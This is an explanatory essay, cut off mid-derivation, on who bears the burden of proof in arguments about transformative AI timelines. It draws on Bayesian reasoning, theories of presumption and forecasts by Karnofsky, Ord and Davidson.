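# Who bears the burden of proof in arguments about transformative AI timelines

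## What is a timeline claim, and what would it mean to bear the burden of proof?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of when it will arrive range from next year to next century. Forecasters often agree about what current AI systems can do but disagree about who has to prove their case. One person says that transformative AI may be only a few years away, and that anyone counting on more time should show what will delay it. Another answers that this would be one of the largest events in history, so whoever predicts it must make the case first, and until then it is reasonable to assume that it will not happen soon.

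Writers have criticized both short and long AI timelines for lacking support. The January 2026 post *beware of non evidence based argumentation*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, objects that short forecasts for human-level AI share a "thorough lack of any evidence". The post uses "evidence" in the sense of evidence-based policy, which is already a choice about how much proof is enough. Ten years earlier, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) discussed the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and wrote that he could find no systematic arguments for that view.

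### What is supposed to arrive

Holden Karnofsky wrote that 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, to explain what it meant by transformative AI. His short definition is AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he added a longer definition that AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

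- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The scale of change implied by "transformative AI" is easy to underestimate. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. Companies and governments use "transformative" far more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes the White House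 and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers on how AI is transforming life and work, and finds it unclear what level of change either had in mind. Evidence that AI is transforming an industry in this looser sense does little to support a forecast of transformative AI.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a different target, usually defined as AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes it as "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", one of several definitions that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists and rejects. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AGI against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, split into ten equally weighted mental abilities that exclude physical skill. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored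 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

Other definitions lead to different conclusions about the same systems. In February 2026, four researchers argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI by reasonable standards already exists, as the philosophy site Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A reply, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argued that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a similar claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was supported only under the family that measures task performance. It was not supported under three others, and the result for the economic family was undecided because there was too little evidence that AI was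 replacing workers. If the *Nature* argument is right, "AGI by 2030" needs no further proof, but its truth would not show whether the economy is about to change.

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, proposed a third target partly to escape this argument. He calls it PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and defines it as one AI system, or a collection of them, that can do all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. At present the number of human minds limits the pace of invention. Systems that could do all of this work, including making more and better systems, would remove that limit, and each round of ideas would provide the resources to build more systems, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky thinks something narrower than AGI could do this. His definition doesn't specify how much faster science would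 have to go.

What a forecaster has to show depends on the target. A forecast of AGI requires showing that machines will match people in almost every domain, so one persistent gap, such as memory, would defeat it. Someone predicting PASTA can ignore gaps that do not matter to research, but must show that AI will cover every step of the research process, because any step left to people could limit the rest to human speed. Transformative AI could arrive by more routes, and a sceptic has to find a reason to doubt all of them. Under Karnofsky's short definition, though, the forecaster has to predict the AI's effect on the world as well as its abilities.

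Forecasts vary with how the milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Aguilera Briones cites, the median year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. For the similar-sounding milestone of full automation of labour, it was 2116. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive by the same deadline, the end of 2027.

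A sharper definition does not always help. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses as his milestone the point at which AI causes civilisation-scale changes, such as doubling the global rate of technological progress. A reader of the Forum's copy objected that people would argue for years over whether the world had passed that point. Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that served his purpose. If the milestone is instead AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecast depends on the last 1%, some of which people may reserve for humans because of legal responsibility, and someone must still work out how that date relates to the dangers that matter.

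### A date stands for a distribution

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI or AGI arrives. Short timelines put most of the probability within about ten years, long timelines put most of it several decades away, and many people's timelines fall in between. A single year is often a poor summary of the distribution. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for the arrival of AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. He has since moved his forecasts earlier.

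Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Sam, show how much a single date can conceal. At the end of 2026 they give these probabilities that transformative AI will have arrived by the end of each year:

| | 2031 | 2036 | 2046 | 2066 | 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Sam | 1% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |

Suppose Ruth and Sam both give 2046 as their median date for transformative AI. Ruth's probability that it arrives within ten years is six times Sam's, and so is her probability that it takes more than forty. A government with a ten-year plan ought to draw different conclusions from the two forecasts, even though the median is the same.

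"AGI by 2030" and "no AGI before 2050" are both strong claims about the future. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. Someone who is 90% sure of the first claim at the end of 2026 has to put that chance at about 44% a year for four years. Someone who is 90% sure of the second has to put it below half a percent a year for twenty-three years. The second claim is also stronger than a denial of the first. A critic who refutes the case for 2030 has shown nothing yet about whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and so has not established that it won't arrive before 2050.

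### Burden, presumption, standard and prior

A burden of proof is a duty to support a claim, and failing to do so counts against whoever has the duty. Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury write in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) that, on the usual understanding, if the side with the burden fails, the other side's view wins by default. For example, a tenant might tell her landlord that the boiler will break down this winter, and he might reply that it has run for years. If the tenant has the burden and offers no support, they carry on as if the boiler were sound. "The boiler is sound" is then the presumption, a position that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. The standard of proof is how strong that reason must be, such as "more likely than not". Burdens also come in degrees, according to a FutureLearn online lesson on Dare and Kingsbury's work, and a heavier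 burden requires more or better evidence than the opponent has to produce.

Probability gives these ideas a size. Suppose one boiler in ten of this make and age fails in a given winter. That is the prior, the probability of the claim before anyone considers the evidence in dispute. Now the boiler starts to bang. Say that 60% of boilers about to fail make this noise, and 10% of the others do. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 60 to 10, or six. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence. For a claim H and evidence E, its odds form is:

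P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. This follows from dividing Bayes' theorem for H by Bayes' theorem for not-H, which cancels the overall probability of the evidence. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 6 raises those odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

So the tenant has good evidence but still hasn't shown that a breakdown is more likely than not. To get from odds of 1 to 9 to even odds, she needed a likelihood ratio of nine. If one such boiler in five failed each winter, the odds would start at 1 to 4, and the same bang would raise the probability of a breakdown to 60%. A neighbour's report of the same noise would not help her, because multiplying by six again would count one piece of evidence twice.

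The size of the burden is therefore the gap between the prior and the standard. Someone who starts at 1% for transformative AI within ten years needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 20% needs a ratio of four. Two people with different priors can thus agree on the strength of every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether the burden has been met. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky interprets the common reaction that such forecasts are too wild to accept without very good arguments as a low prior that evidence can raise.

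Ruth and Sam can use the same arithmetic to work out how much they would learn by waiting. Ten years without transformative AI has a probability of 70% on Ruth's distribution and 95% on Sam's, so that outcome would favour Sam's by a ratio of only about 1.4. If transformative AI arrived within those ten years, that would favour Ruth's by a ratio of six.

### Believing, arguing and acting

People who ask who has the burden of proof may be asking what to believe, who must speak next in a discussion, or what to do in the meantime. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, in *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness*, separate the first two. An attitudinal burden is a requirement to have enough evidence for what one believes, and a dialectical burden is a requirement to give supporting arguments in a discussion. Whether or not anyone challenges them, the tenant who has listened to the boiler all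 night has evidence for her belief, and the landlord who has never looked at it has too little for his confidence. Once she has mentioned the noise, he can fairly be expected to reply, perhaps by saying that the pipes have always banged, even though the probability of a breakdown is still below half.

The decision also depends on costs. If a $150 service would prevent a breakdown costing $1,000, the service is worth buying whenever the probability of a breakdown is above 15%. It was not worth buying at the prior of 10%, but it clearly is at 40%. The landlord can therefore call the engineer while still believing that the boiler will probably last the winter.

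People arguing about AI slide from one of these questions to another. Ord worries about ministers who hear that the evidence cannot establish a date and then plan on whichever date they like. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts find that outcome credible too. The mayor is right that nobody has proved an eruption is coming, but the lack of proof does not justify leaving the town unprepared.

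In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky discusses a sceptic who wants to hear no more until a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts has reached a consensus. He accepts the lack of consensus as a reason to look for flaws before believing the forecasts, but not as a reason to put off acting on them. If greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science did not yet exist, he argues, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the science before cutting emissions. The comparison relies on a danger that turned out to be real, and false alarms do harm too. It can persuade someone who already thinks transformative AI has an appreciable chance of arriving soon to act, but it gives nobody else a reason to raise their estimate of that chance.

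Some of the disagreement between people with short and long timelines may come from the same confusion. Ord points out that people who worry about AI talk about the next few years because transformative AI has a decent chance of arriving then and would matter so much if it did, while more cautious people talk about later decades because those are more probable. Both groups are right under Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years.

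## When may one side of an argument demand proof from the other?

Someone who says it is reasonable to expect an ordinary future until the case for transformative AI has been made is relying on a presumption. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop, gave the best-known account of presumptions in his textbook *Elements of Rhetoric*. He held that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution, and another against anything "contrary to the prevailing opinion". For him, a presumption is like occupied ground, which the people holding it can keep until someone gives a sufficient reason to move them. It does not mean that existing institutions are probably good or that prevailing opinions are probably true. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) surveys Whately's account and the theories that followed it.

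Whately thought that one presumption could rebut another. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change. He can answer that every restriction is in itself an evil, so there is also a presumption in favour of removing it, and its defenders must show why it is necessary. In arguments about AI, one person can presume that the next decade will be much like the last, and another can reply with the presumption that AI will go on improving as it has. Whately left it to common sense to decide which presumption is stronger, but that doesn't help people whose common sense differs.

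He also recognised a presumption in favour of the most eminent people in a field. But he thought it was often balanced by an opposing presumption that experts favour whatever makes them look superior to outsiders. If so, a leading AI researcher's forecast might start with no advantage.

The logician Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that, outside courts and similar institutions, nobody has the authority to decide who is presumed right. A presumption in favour of prevailing opinion may then be only an appeal to popularity. Sidgwick thought that demanding proof in ordinary argument is "to request it as a favour". The only penalty for refusing is that the claim remains untested and an inquiring audience remains unconvinced.

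Later writers tried to explain what a presumption rests on. Gary Cronkhite gave it to whichever position somebody attacks first, so it depends only on who started the dispute. Nicholas Rescher gave it to the most plausible alternative. Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought presumptions are for people who must act before they know the facts, and that anyone under no such pressure may reserve judgment. Godden and Walton treat a presumption as a status a claim can have and lose. While a claim has it, anyone who rejects the claim must give reasons. Those reasons can fall well short of proving the opposite, and if they succeed, the claim becomes an open question again. So showing that there is no good reason to presume an ordinary next ten years does not show that transformative AI will arrive in that time.

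### Uneven burdens and the search for truth

Dare and Kingsbury argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that people put the burden of proof on one side far too readily. They think an uneven burden is legitimate only if it helps a discussion achieve its aim, and that it usually does not help when the aim is truth.

In formal debates, under one debating association's guidelines, an argument stands until the other team rebuts it, and adjudicators cannot penalise an error that the other team fails to point out. This makes sense as a test of the debaters' skill, but someone trying to find the truth would not let a known error stand. Courts also put some aims ahead of truth. The presumption of innocence protects people from wrongful punishment, and a court that applies it treats the defendant as innocent without taking a view on whether he is. Dare and Kingsbury give the example of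 Chris Fowlie, president of a New Zealand group campaigning to reform marijuana laws. Police found marijuana in his pocket, but the judge ruled the search unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge.

In their example about safety, Tim hires a handyman to clear leaves from his upstairs gutters. The handyman's ladder is too short, so Tim offers his own, and the handyman asks whether it is safe. Tim has the burden of proof because one possible mistake is much worse than the other, not because he is the one making an assertion. If he is wrong to call the ladder safe, the handyman may fall, whereas if the handyman is wrong to distrust it, the leaves stay in the gutters. It is therefore reasonable to act as if the ladder were unsafe until someone shows otherwise, although the difference in consequences is not evidence about whether it is safe.

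Scientists can use a default in the same way. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1983 two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began to report a link with a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected eight of the 67 submissions to its meeting that year, including Marshall's. At one point he swallowed the bacteria to give himself gastritis. In 1988 he and Warren ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics against the standard treatment, which clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the medical profession placed too heavy a burden on the new theory by treating the old one as true until the evidence against it became overwhelming.

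Many scientists would say that supporters of a new theory ought to do more to prove it than supporters of an old one. Dare and Kingsbury agree that they often have to, but in their view this is because supporters of an established theory have usually collected their evidence already. Both sides need evidence of the same quality. A consensus is a convenient summary of that evidence and adds nothing to it. If this is right, the common expectation of an ordinary 2030s is only as good as the evidence behind it, and people who have never considered the question add no weight by agreeing.

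For someone who cannot inspect the evidence, expert agreement is itself evidence, because experts are more likely to agree on a claim if it is true. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, recommend expert agreement as the usual source of a prior. Astronomers overwhelmingly think it improbable that aliens have travelled to Earth, so people who believe they have must produce strong evidence. Believers in UFOs could reply that they are the experts on UFOs. Pigliucci and Boudry answer that the experts who count are those whom the rest of science already accepts. This test works for UFOs but is harder to apply to AI timelines. AI researchers know the systems, economists know about growth and professional forecasters practise prediction, but none of these groups has an established science of when transformative AI will arrive.

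In the ulcer case, however, a critic whom Dare and Kingsbury quote points out that by the 1980s acid-suppressing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks with almost no side effects, while the first antibiotic widely used against the bacterium did have side effects. This gave doctors some reason to demand more evidence before changing what they prescribed, but no reason to demand more before changing their minds about what causes ulcers.

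Dare and Kingsbury allow exceptions in which an uneven burden helps people find the truth. The seller of a used car knows more about it than the buyer but has a motive to hide its faults, so it makes sense to leave the checking to the buyer, who wants to find them. With income tax, the law instead puts the burden on the better-informed side, because taxpayers hold the records of what they earned. If they do not prove their income, the tax collector's assessment stands.

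An AI company that says its unreleased systems show AGI to be close holds the records, like the taxpayer, and may have a motive to slant them, like the car seller, perhaps because it is raising money. It would be sensible to ask the company both to publish its results, following the tax rule, and to let outsiders test the systems for themselves, following the used-car rule.

### Having evidence and having to produce it

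Aijaz and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Dare and Kingsbury. They think the dispute disappears once people distinguish the attitudinal burden (having enough evidence for one's beliefs) from the dialectical burden (producing arguments in a discussion).

They side with Dare and Kingsbury on attitudinal burdens. When truth is the only aim, these burdens are always even, because any evidence that raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. Someone who moves from 30% to 40% on AGI arriving by 2036 also moves from 70% to 60% on its not arriving by then. These are two descriptions of one belief, so it cannot need more evidence under one than under the other. Attitudinal burdens become uneven only when people must act and one mistake would be worse than the other, as with the ladder. Someone late for an appointment who comes to a fork in the road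 also has to act, but a wrong left turn is as bad as a wrong right turn, so he needs no more evidence for one direction than for the other.

Dialectical burdens are often uneven, even among people who want only the truth, because nobody has time to examine everything. A person who mentions that dinosaurs are extinct need not argue for it, but someone who denies it should explain why. Likewise, anyone who claims that the Crimean War was faked should give their evidence first, since investigating every such claim would waste everyone else's time. Aijaz and colleagues compare these burdens to the rule of thumb that people should answer questions they are asked. Such rules usually make discussion more efficient, and people can set them aside when they do not.

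The burden also shifts as evidence comes in. If the traveller at the fork finds good evidence that his appointment is to the left, a companion who prefers the right must explain why they should reconsider. Pigliucci and Boudry describe the same shift in climate science, where scientists first had to make the case for human-caused warming, and the burden then passed to those who denied it. Even if it was fair in 2016 to ask people who expected AGI soon to make their case first, the burden may have shifted by 2026.

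Who must offer evidence also depends on the purpose of the discussion. Aijaz and colleagues retell a story about the pianist Edward Steuermann. A man told Steuermann he had written an essay proving that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did, and the man accused him of lying. Onlookers who only want to know whether it is possible can take Steuermann's word. But if Steuermann and his critic want to reach agreement, Steuermann has to offer some evidence, which he could easily do by playing a piece from memory. Likewise, when two people try to agree on a timeline, each must defend their view if the other asks.

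*On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations* (Bodlović 2020) similarly distinguishes cognitive presumptions from practical ones. People make a cognitive presumption, such as that the Earth is round, because it is the most plausible candidate for the truth. Bodlović's example of a practical presumption is a couple invited to a party that a man they loathe may attend. The chance that he will be there is about half, and they have to decide quickly. They presume he will be there and stay at home, because a missed party is better than a ruined evening. "There will be no transformative AI in the next ten years" could be a good cognitive presumption but a bad practical one, because it may be the most likely outcome and still be dangerous to plan on.

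The philosopher William Lycan proposed that anyone who maintains that something is impossible, when it is not obviously so, "owes us an argument". This default seems to favour people who expect AGI. Aijaz and colleagues point out that it might entitle people to believe the thing possible without any evidence, which is very controversial. It might mean only that, as the debate stands, they need not argue further until someone gives them a new reason to doubt it. The milder reading is easy to accept, but even the stronger one would do little to support a forecast, because something can be possible and still have one chance in a million of happening by 2030.

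### Does a belief have to pass a threshold?

A burden of proof needs a standard for when it has been met. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) measures an argument's strength without needing such a standard. It uses the prior and the likelihood ratio, so an argument is stronger the more it raises the probability of its conclusion.

A year later the same two psychologists, Hahn and Oaksford, argued that writers on argument had been too quick to borrow the burden of proof from law. A jury has to convict or acquit, so it needs to know how sure it must be, but people who only want to know what is true can adjust their degrees of belief without setting such a threshold. In a passage that Aijaz and colleagues quote, Hahn and Oaksford saw little point in speaking of a burden unless there is "a threshold degree of conviction above which an action should be adopted".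 Vorms and Hahn (2019) start from the same idea in *In the space of reasonable doubt*. They treat reasonable doubt as falling short of a probability threshold for action, then discuss the limits of that definition.

Suppose a good argument raises a listener's probability for AGI by 2030 from 5% to 15%. Anyone who judges the discussion by whether the speaker met the burden of proof will conclude that the speaker failed, even though the argument tripled the listener's estimate.

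In *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, Walton and Macagno (2010) defend applying the legal concept of burden of proof to everyday arguments. They use an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which A wants M to invest in his property and B wants M not to. M will not invest unless he is convinced that it will pay, so A loses if M remains in doubt, and B can win without saying anything. Walton and Macagno call this a global burden. The parties settle it at the start, and it stays with A throughout. Smaller, local burdens pass back and forth. For example, A says that a town planner expects values in the area to rise, B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A answers that many other experts agree with him.

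This describes many everyday arguments well, but it does not show that Hahn and Oaksford were wrong. M must decide whether to invest, and his need to choose creates the threshold. If he only wanted to estimate the property's value in ten years, B's silence would not give him a figure. Walton and Macagno themselves accept that some kinds of discussion, such as negotiation, have no global burden of proof.

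They also distinguish a dispute, in which each side has a thesis to prove, from a dissent, in which one side has a thesis and the other only doubts it. A sceptic who says "you have not shown that AGI will arrive by 2030" is dissenting and needs no forecast of her own. If she goes on to say that AGI won't arrive before 2050, she is in a dispute and must support that claim. She can have good objections to other people's forecasts and very weak support for her own. Pigliucci and Boudry recall Whately's warning about this danger, which he compared to that of a garrison that may be safe inside its fort but lose everything by marching out to fight in the open.

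### When missing evidence counts

The legal scholar Richard Gaskins, quoted by Walton and Macagno, sums up an increasingly common style of public argument as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong." Logic textbooks call this the argument from ignorance and usually list it as a fallacy. A stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But people reason the same way when they conclude that a drug is safe because tests have found no toxic effects, and that is often sensible. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are weak because of their content, not their form.

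When evidence E has not appeared, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim H by the likelihood ratio P(no E | H) / P(no E | not H). The absence of evidence therefore counts heavily against a claim if the evidence would very probably have appeared had the claim been true, and counts for little if it would probably have been missing anyway.

The people running two drug trials could both truthfully report that they had found no evidence of toxicity, even though one result lowers the probability of toxicity much more than the other. Suppose the drug has a 20% chance of being toxic, which is odds of 1 to 4. A large trial would detect toxic effects 95% of the time if the drug were toxic, and would wrongly report them 10% of the time if it were not. Finding nothing therefore has a probability of 5% if the drug is toxic and 90% if it is not, a ratio of 1 to 18. That result lowers the odds to 1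 to 72, so the probability that the drug is toxic falls to about 1.4%. A tiny trial with the same rate of false alarms might detect toxic effects only 20% of the time if the drug were toxic. Finding nothing would then have a probability of 80% if the drug is toxic and 90% if it is not, and the probability of toxicity would fall only to about 18%.

The argument for ghosts is like the argument from the tiny trial. Hahn and Oaksford explain that it is very weak because nobody thinks we have a test that would detect a ghost if there were one, and because most people already thought ghosts very improbable. Pigliucci and Boudry apply the same reasoning to fossils and UFOs. Fossils form only in rare conditions, so biologists expect gaps in the record even if the theory of evolution is true. But if alien spacecraft had been visiting for decades, we would expect better evidence than blurry photographs.

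People on both sides of the timelines debate argue from missing evidence. Suppose a sceptic says, at the end of 2026, that AI has not yet made the world economy grow noticeably faster, so transformative AI is not on its way. The strength of this argument depends on how soon transformative AI is predicted to arrive. Ruth, the invented forecaster who gives it a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, might think there would be no visible speed-up yet in 90% of cases where it arrives by then and 99% of cases where it doesn't. If she had not already taken the missing speed-up into account, she should lower her estimate to 28%. The same evidence should matter more to a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If he thinks such an early arrival would have left visible signs by now half the time, he should lower his estimate to about 5%.

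An optimist about progress may argue that nobody has found an obstacle that will stop AI from reaching AGI, so there is none. The strength of this argument depends on whether researchers would have noticed an obstacle in advance. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious obstacle, and that researchers would have identified a real one by now 30% of the time and announced a false one 5% of the time if none existed. Finding nothing then lowers the chance of an obstacle from 50% to 42%. This is weak evidence for the optimist, and it would be stronger if researchers were better at foreseeing obstacles. Neither side should say "there is no evidence" without adding how hard anyone has looked and what they could have expected to find.

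### Three rules and two forecasts

People who want to put the burden of proof on their opponents tend to argue that it falls on whoever makes an assertion, whoever departs from the consensus, or whoever claims that something is impossible. We can test these three rules on the claims that AGI will arrive by 2030 and that it won't arrive before 2050.

"Whoever asserts must prove" has several meanings. Read literally, it puts a burden on both sides, because both assert something. Bodlović lists three other readings, on which the burden falls only on the person who speaks first, only on the person who says something controversial, or only on the person who makes a positive claim. The first gives different answers depending on who happened to start the conversation. The third seems to exempt someone who says that AGI won't arrive before 2050, but she could make much the same claim in positive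 terms by saying that people will remain better than any machine at some kinds of mental work until 2050. Pigliucci and Boudry reject the third reading because claims can be reworded in this way, and they also give a historical counterexample. Historians who say that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps make a positive claim, but the evidence for it is so strong that the burden falls on anyone who denies it.

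The result of the consensus rule depends on which forecast counts as the consensus. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates were 2047 for machines that outdo human workers at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Neither milestone is quite AGI. If the first stands in for AGI, both claims depart from the consensus, since the researchers thought it more likely than not that such machines would exist before 2050. If the second does, only the claim about 2030 departs. Someone who preferred the much earlier dates of Lifland and colleagues would say that only the claim about 2050 departs.

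The rule about impossibility does not apply to the claim about 2030. It applies to the claim about 2050 only if that claim is based on the view that machines cannot do certain things, rather than on a guess that the work will take a long time.

| Who must prove? | "AGI by 2030" | "No AGI before 2050" |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever asserts | Must prove | Must prove |
| Whoever makes a positive claim | Must prove | Exempt, until someone rewords it |
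| Whoever departs from the survey's 2047 median | Must prove | Must prove |
| Whoever departs from the survey's 2116 median | Must prove | Exempt |
| Whoever claims impossibility | Exempt | Must prove, if the reason is that machines can't do it |

A sceptic who thinks that machines will never understand language can cite the 2116 median to demand proof from her opponent, and he can cite Lycan to demand proof from her. If failing to meet a burden means that the other side wins by default, then whoever demanded proof last is winning.

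If one side claims that AGI will arrive by 2030 and the other claims that it won't arrive before 2050, both may have the burden of proof and fail to meet it. By default, the denial of each claim would then stand. Together, the denials amount to a forecast that AGI will arrive between 2031 and 2049, which nobody has argued for.

The problem comes from letting an unmet burden of proof decide what is true. If an unmet burden means only that a claim still lacks support, we can ask both people for reasons without contradiction, and the rules only help decide who should speak next. What each person should believe in the meantime depends on the prior and the available evidence. The rules help even less when the claims are probabilities. If one person gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 1%, both have made an assertion and neither has called it impossible. Each needs grounds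 for their number, and the person who says 1% cannot claim to be simply waiting for proof, because 1% is also an estimate.

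## How improbable is transformative AI before the details are examined?

People who ask for proof that AI will soon transform the world often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the saying famous in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979) and his television series *Cosmos*. The best-known argument for it is in David Hume's "Of Miracles" (1748). If a man says he saw a dead person come back to life, Hume asks which is more probable, that it happened or "that this person should either deceive or be deceived". Hume concludes that we should believe the man only if it would be more miraculous for his report to be false than for the event to have happened.

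Hume compares the prior probability of an event with the chance that someone would report it even if it had not happened. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets, and a newspaper misprints the winning number once in a thousand draws. The number it prints had one chance in ten million of winning, yet readers can be 99.9% sure that it won, because a misprint would hardly ever produce that number. Now suppose a friend says that his ticket has won. His ticket had the same chance, but if one loser in a thousand would make this joke, the probability that he has won is about 1 in 10,000.

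"Extraordinary evidence" therefore means evidence that would be very improbable if the claim were false. Several weak pieces of evidence can together meet this standard. Seven independent pieces, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, have a combined likelihood ratio of 128, which is enough to raise a prior of 1% to above 50%.

It is harder to say what makes a claim extraordinary. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the word for a claim with a low prior probability. The saying then follows from Bayes' rule, but this definition does not help anyone decide which claims are extraordinary. A claim can be dramatic without being improbable, such as an astronomer's prediction that the sky over a city will go dark at noon on a certain day next year. Transformative AI would change the world enormously, but a low prior also requires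 some reason to think that changes of this kind are rare or difficult.

Karnofsky looked for such reasons in 2021. He thinks people who call a forecast too wild are usually comparing it with something that makes it look very unlikely. If a founder says her company will be the next Google, for example, they think of all the other start-ups whose founders expected the same. He had to defend his own forecast against comparisons like this. He gave PASTA, or something close enough to count as transformative AI, more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

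### One century among thousands

Karnofsky also gave a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. He thought AI might soon end humans' role as the main force in world events, and might lead to a stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and lasts for billions of years.

The objection he took most seriously is that there are many centuries, and almost none of them can be the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior for any one of them is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

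Karnofsky replies that centuries are not interchangeable. If billions of years lie ahead, we are among the earliest people, and early people may have an unusual influence on what follows. For most of human history there were also very few people and hardly any technological progress. He thinks it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 100,000 years, which gives each of those thousand centuries a chance of about 1 in 1,000. He accepts that this is about a hundredth of his own figure. He needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176 to get from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, and would need a ratio of about 17,600 if he started from 1 in 100,000.

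He finds some of that evidence in economic history. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier centuries combined, and he estimates that it can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. If the most important century must fall within this period of fast growth, it is one of about 82, and the ratio he needs drops to about 14. But that condition is a large assumption, because the most important century could come long after growth has slowed.

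Karnofsky also distrusts any rule that would lead people to conclude that they don't live in the most important century even when they do. But a rule can be good even if it misleads a few people. Before a lottery draw, every player is right to believe that they will probably lose, even though this misleads the eventual winner. The rule becomes bad only if players keep applying it after they see the winning number.

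The prior probability that this is the most important century is not the prior probability of transformative AI. Karnofsky compares transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which have both happened, and neither necessarily took place in the most important century.

### Seventy years without success

Another common reason for doubt is that researchers have tried for decades to build AGI without success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates how much weight this failure should carry. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year she learns how much work has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about how the systems work or what they can do.

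The mathematics comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the daily chance of sunrise is fixed but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any observations. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2).

Davidson generalises this. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance q of producing AGI. In the simplest version of his model, the probability density for q is b(1 − q)^(b−1), and a larger b puts more weight on small chances. The average value of q is then 1/(1 + b). This is also p, the chance of success in the first year of trying, so b = 1/p − 1. For any given q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. Averaging that over all values of q gives:

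P(no success in n years) = ∫₀¹ (1 − q)^n · b(1 − q)^(b−1) dq = b/(b + n)

In the same way, the chance of no success in n + m years is b/(b + n + m). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m years fail, given that the first n did:

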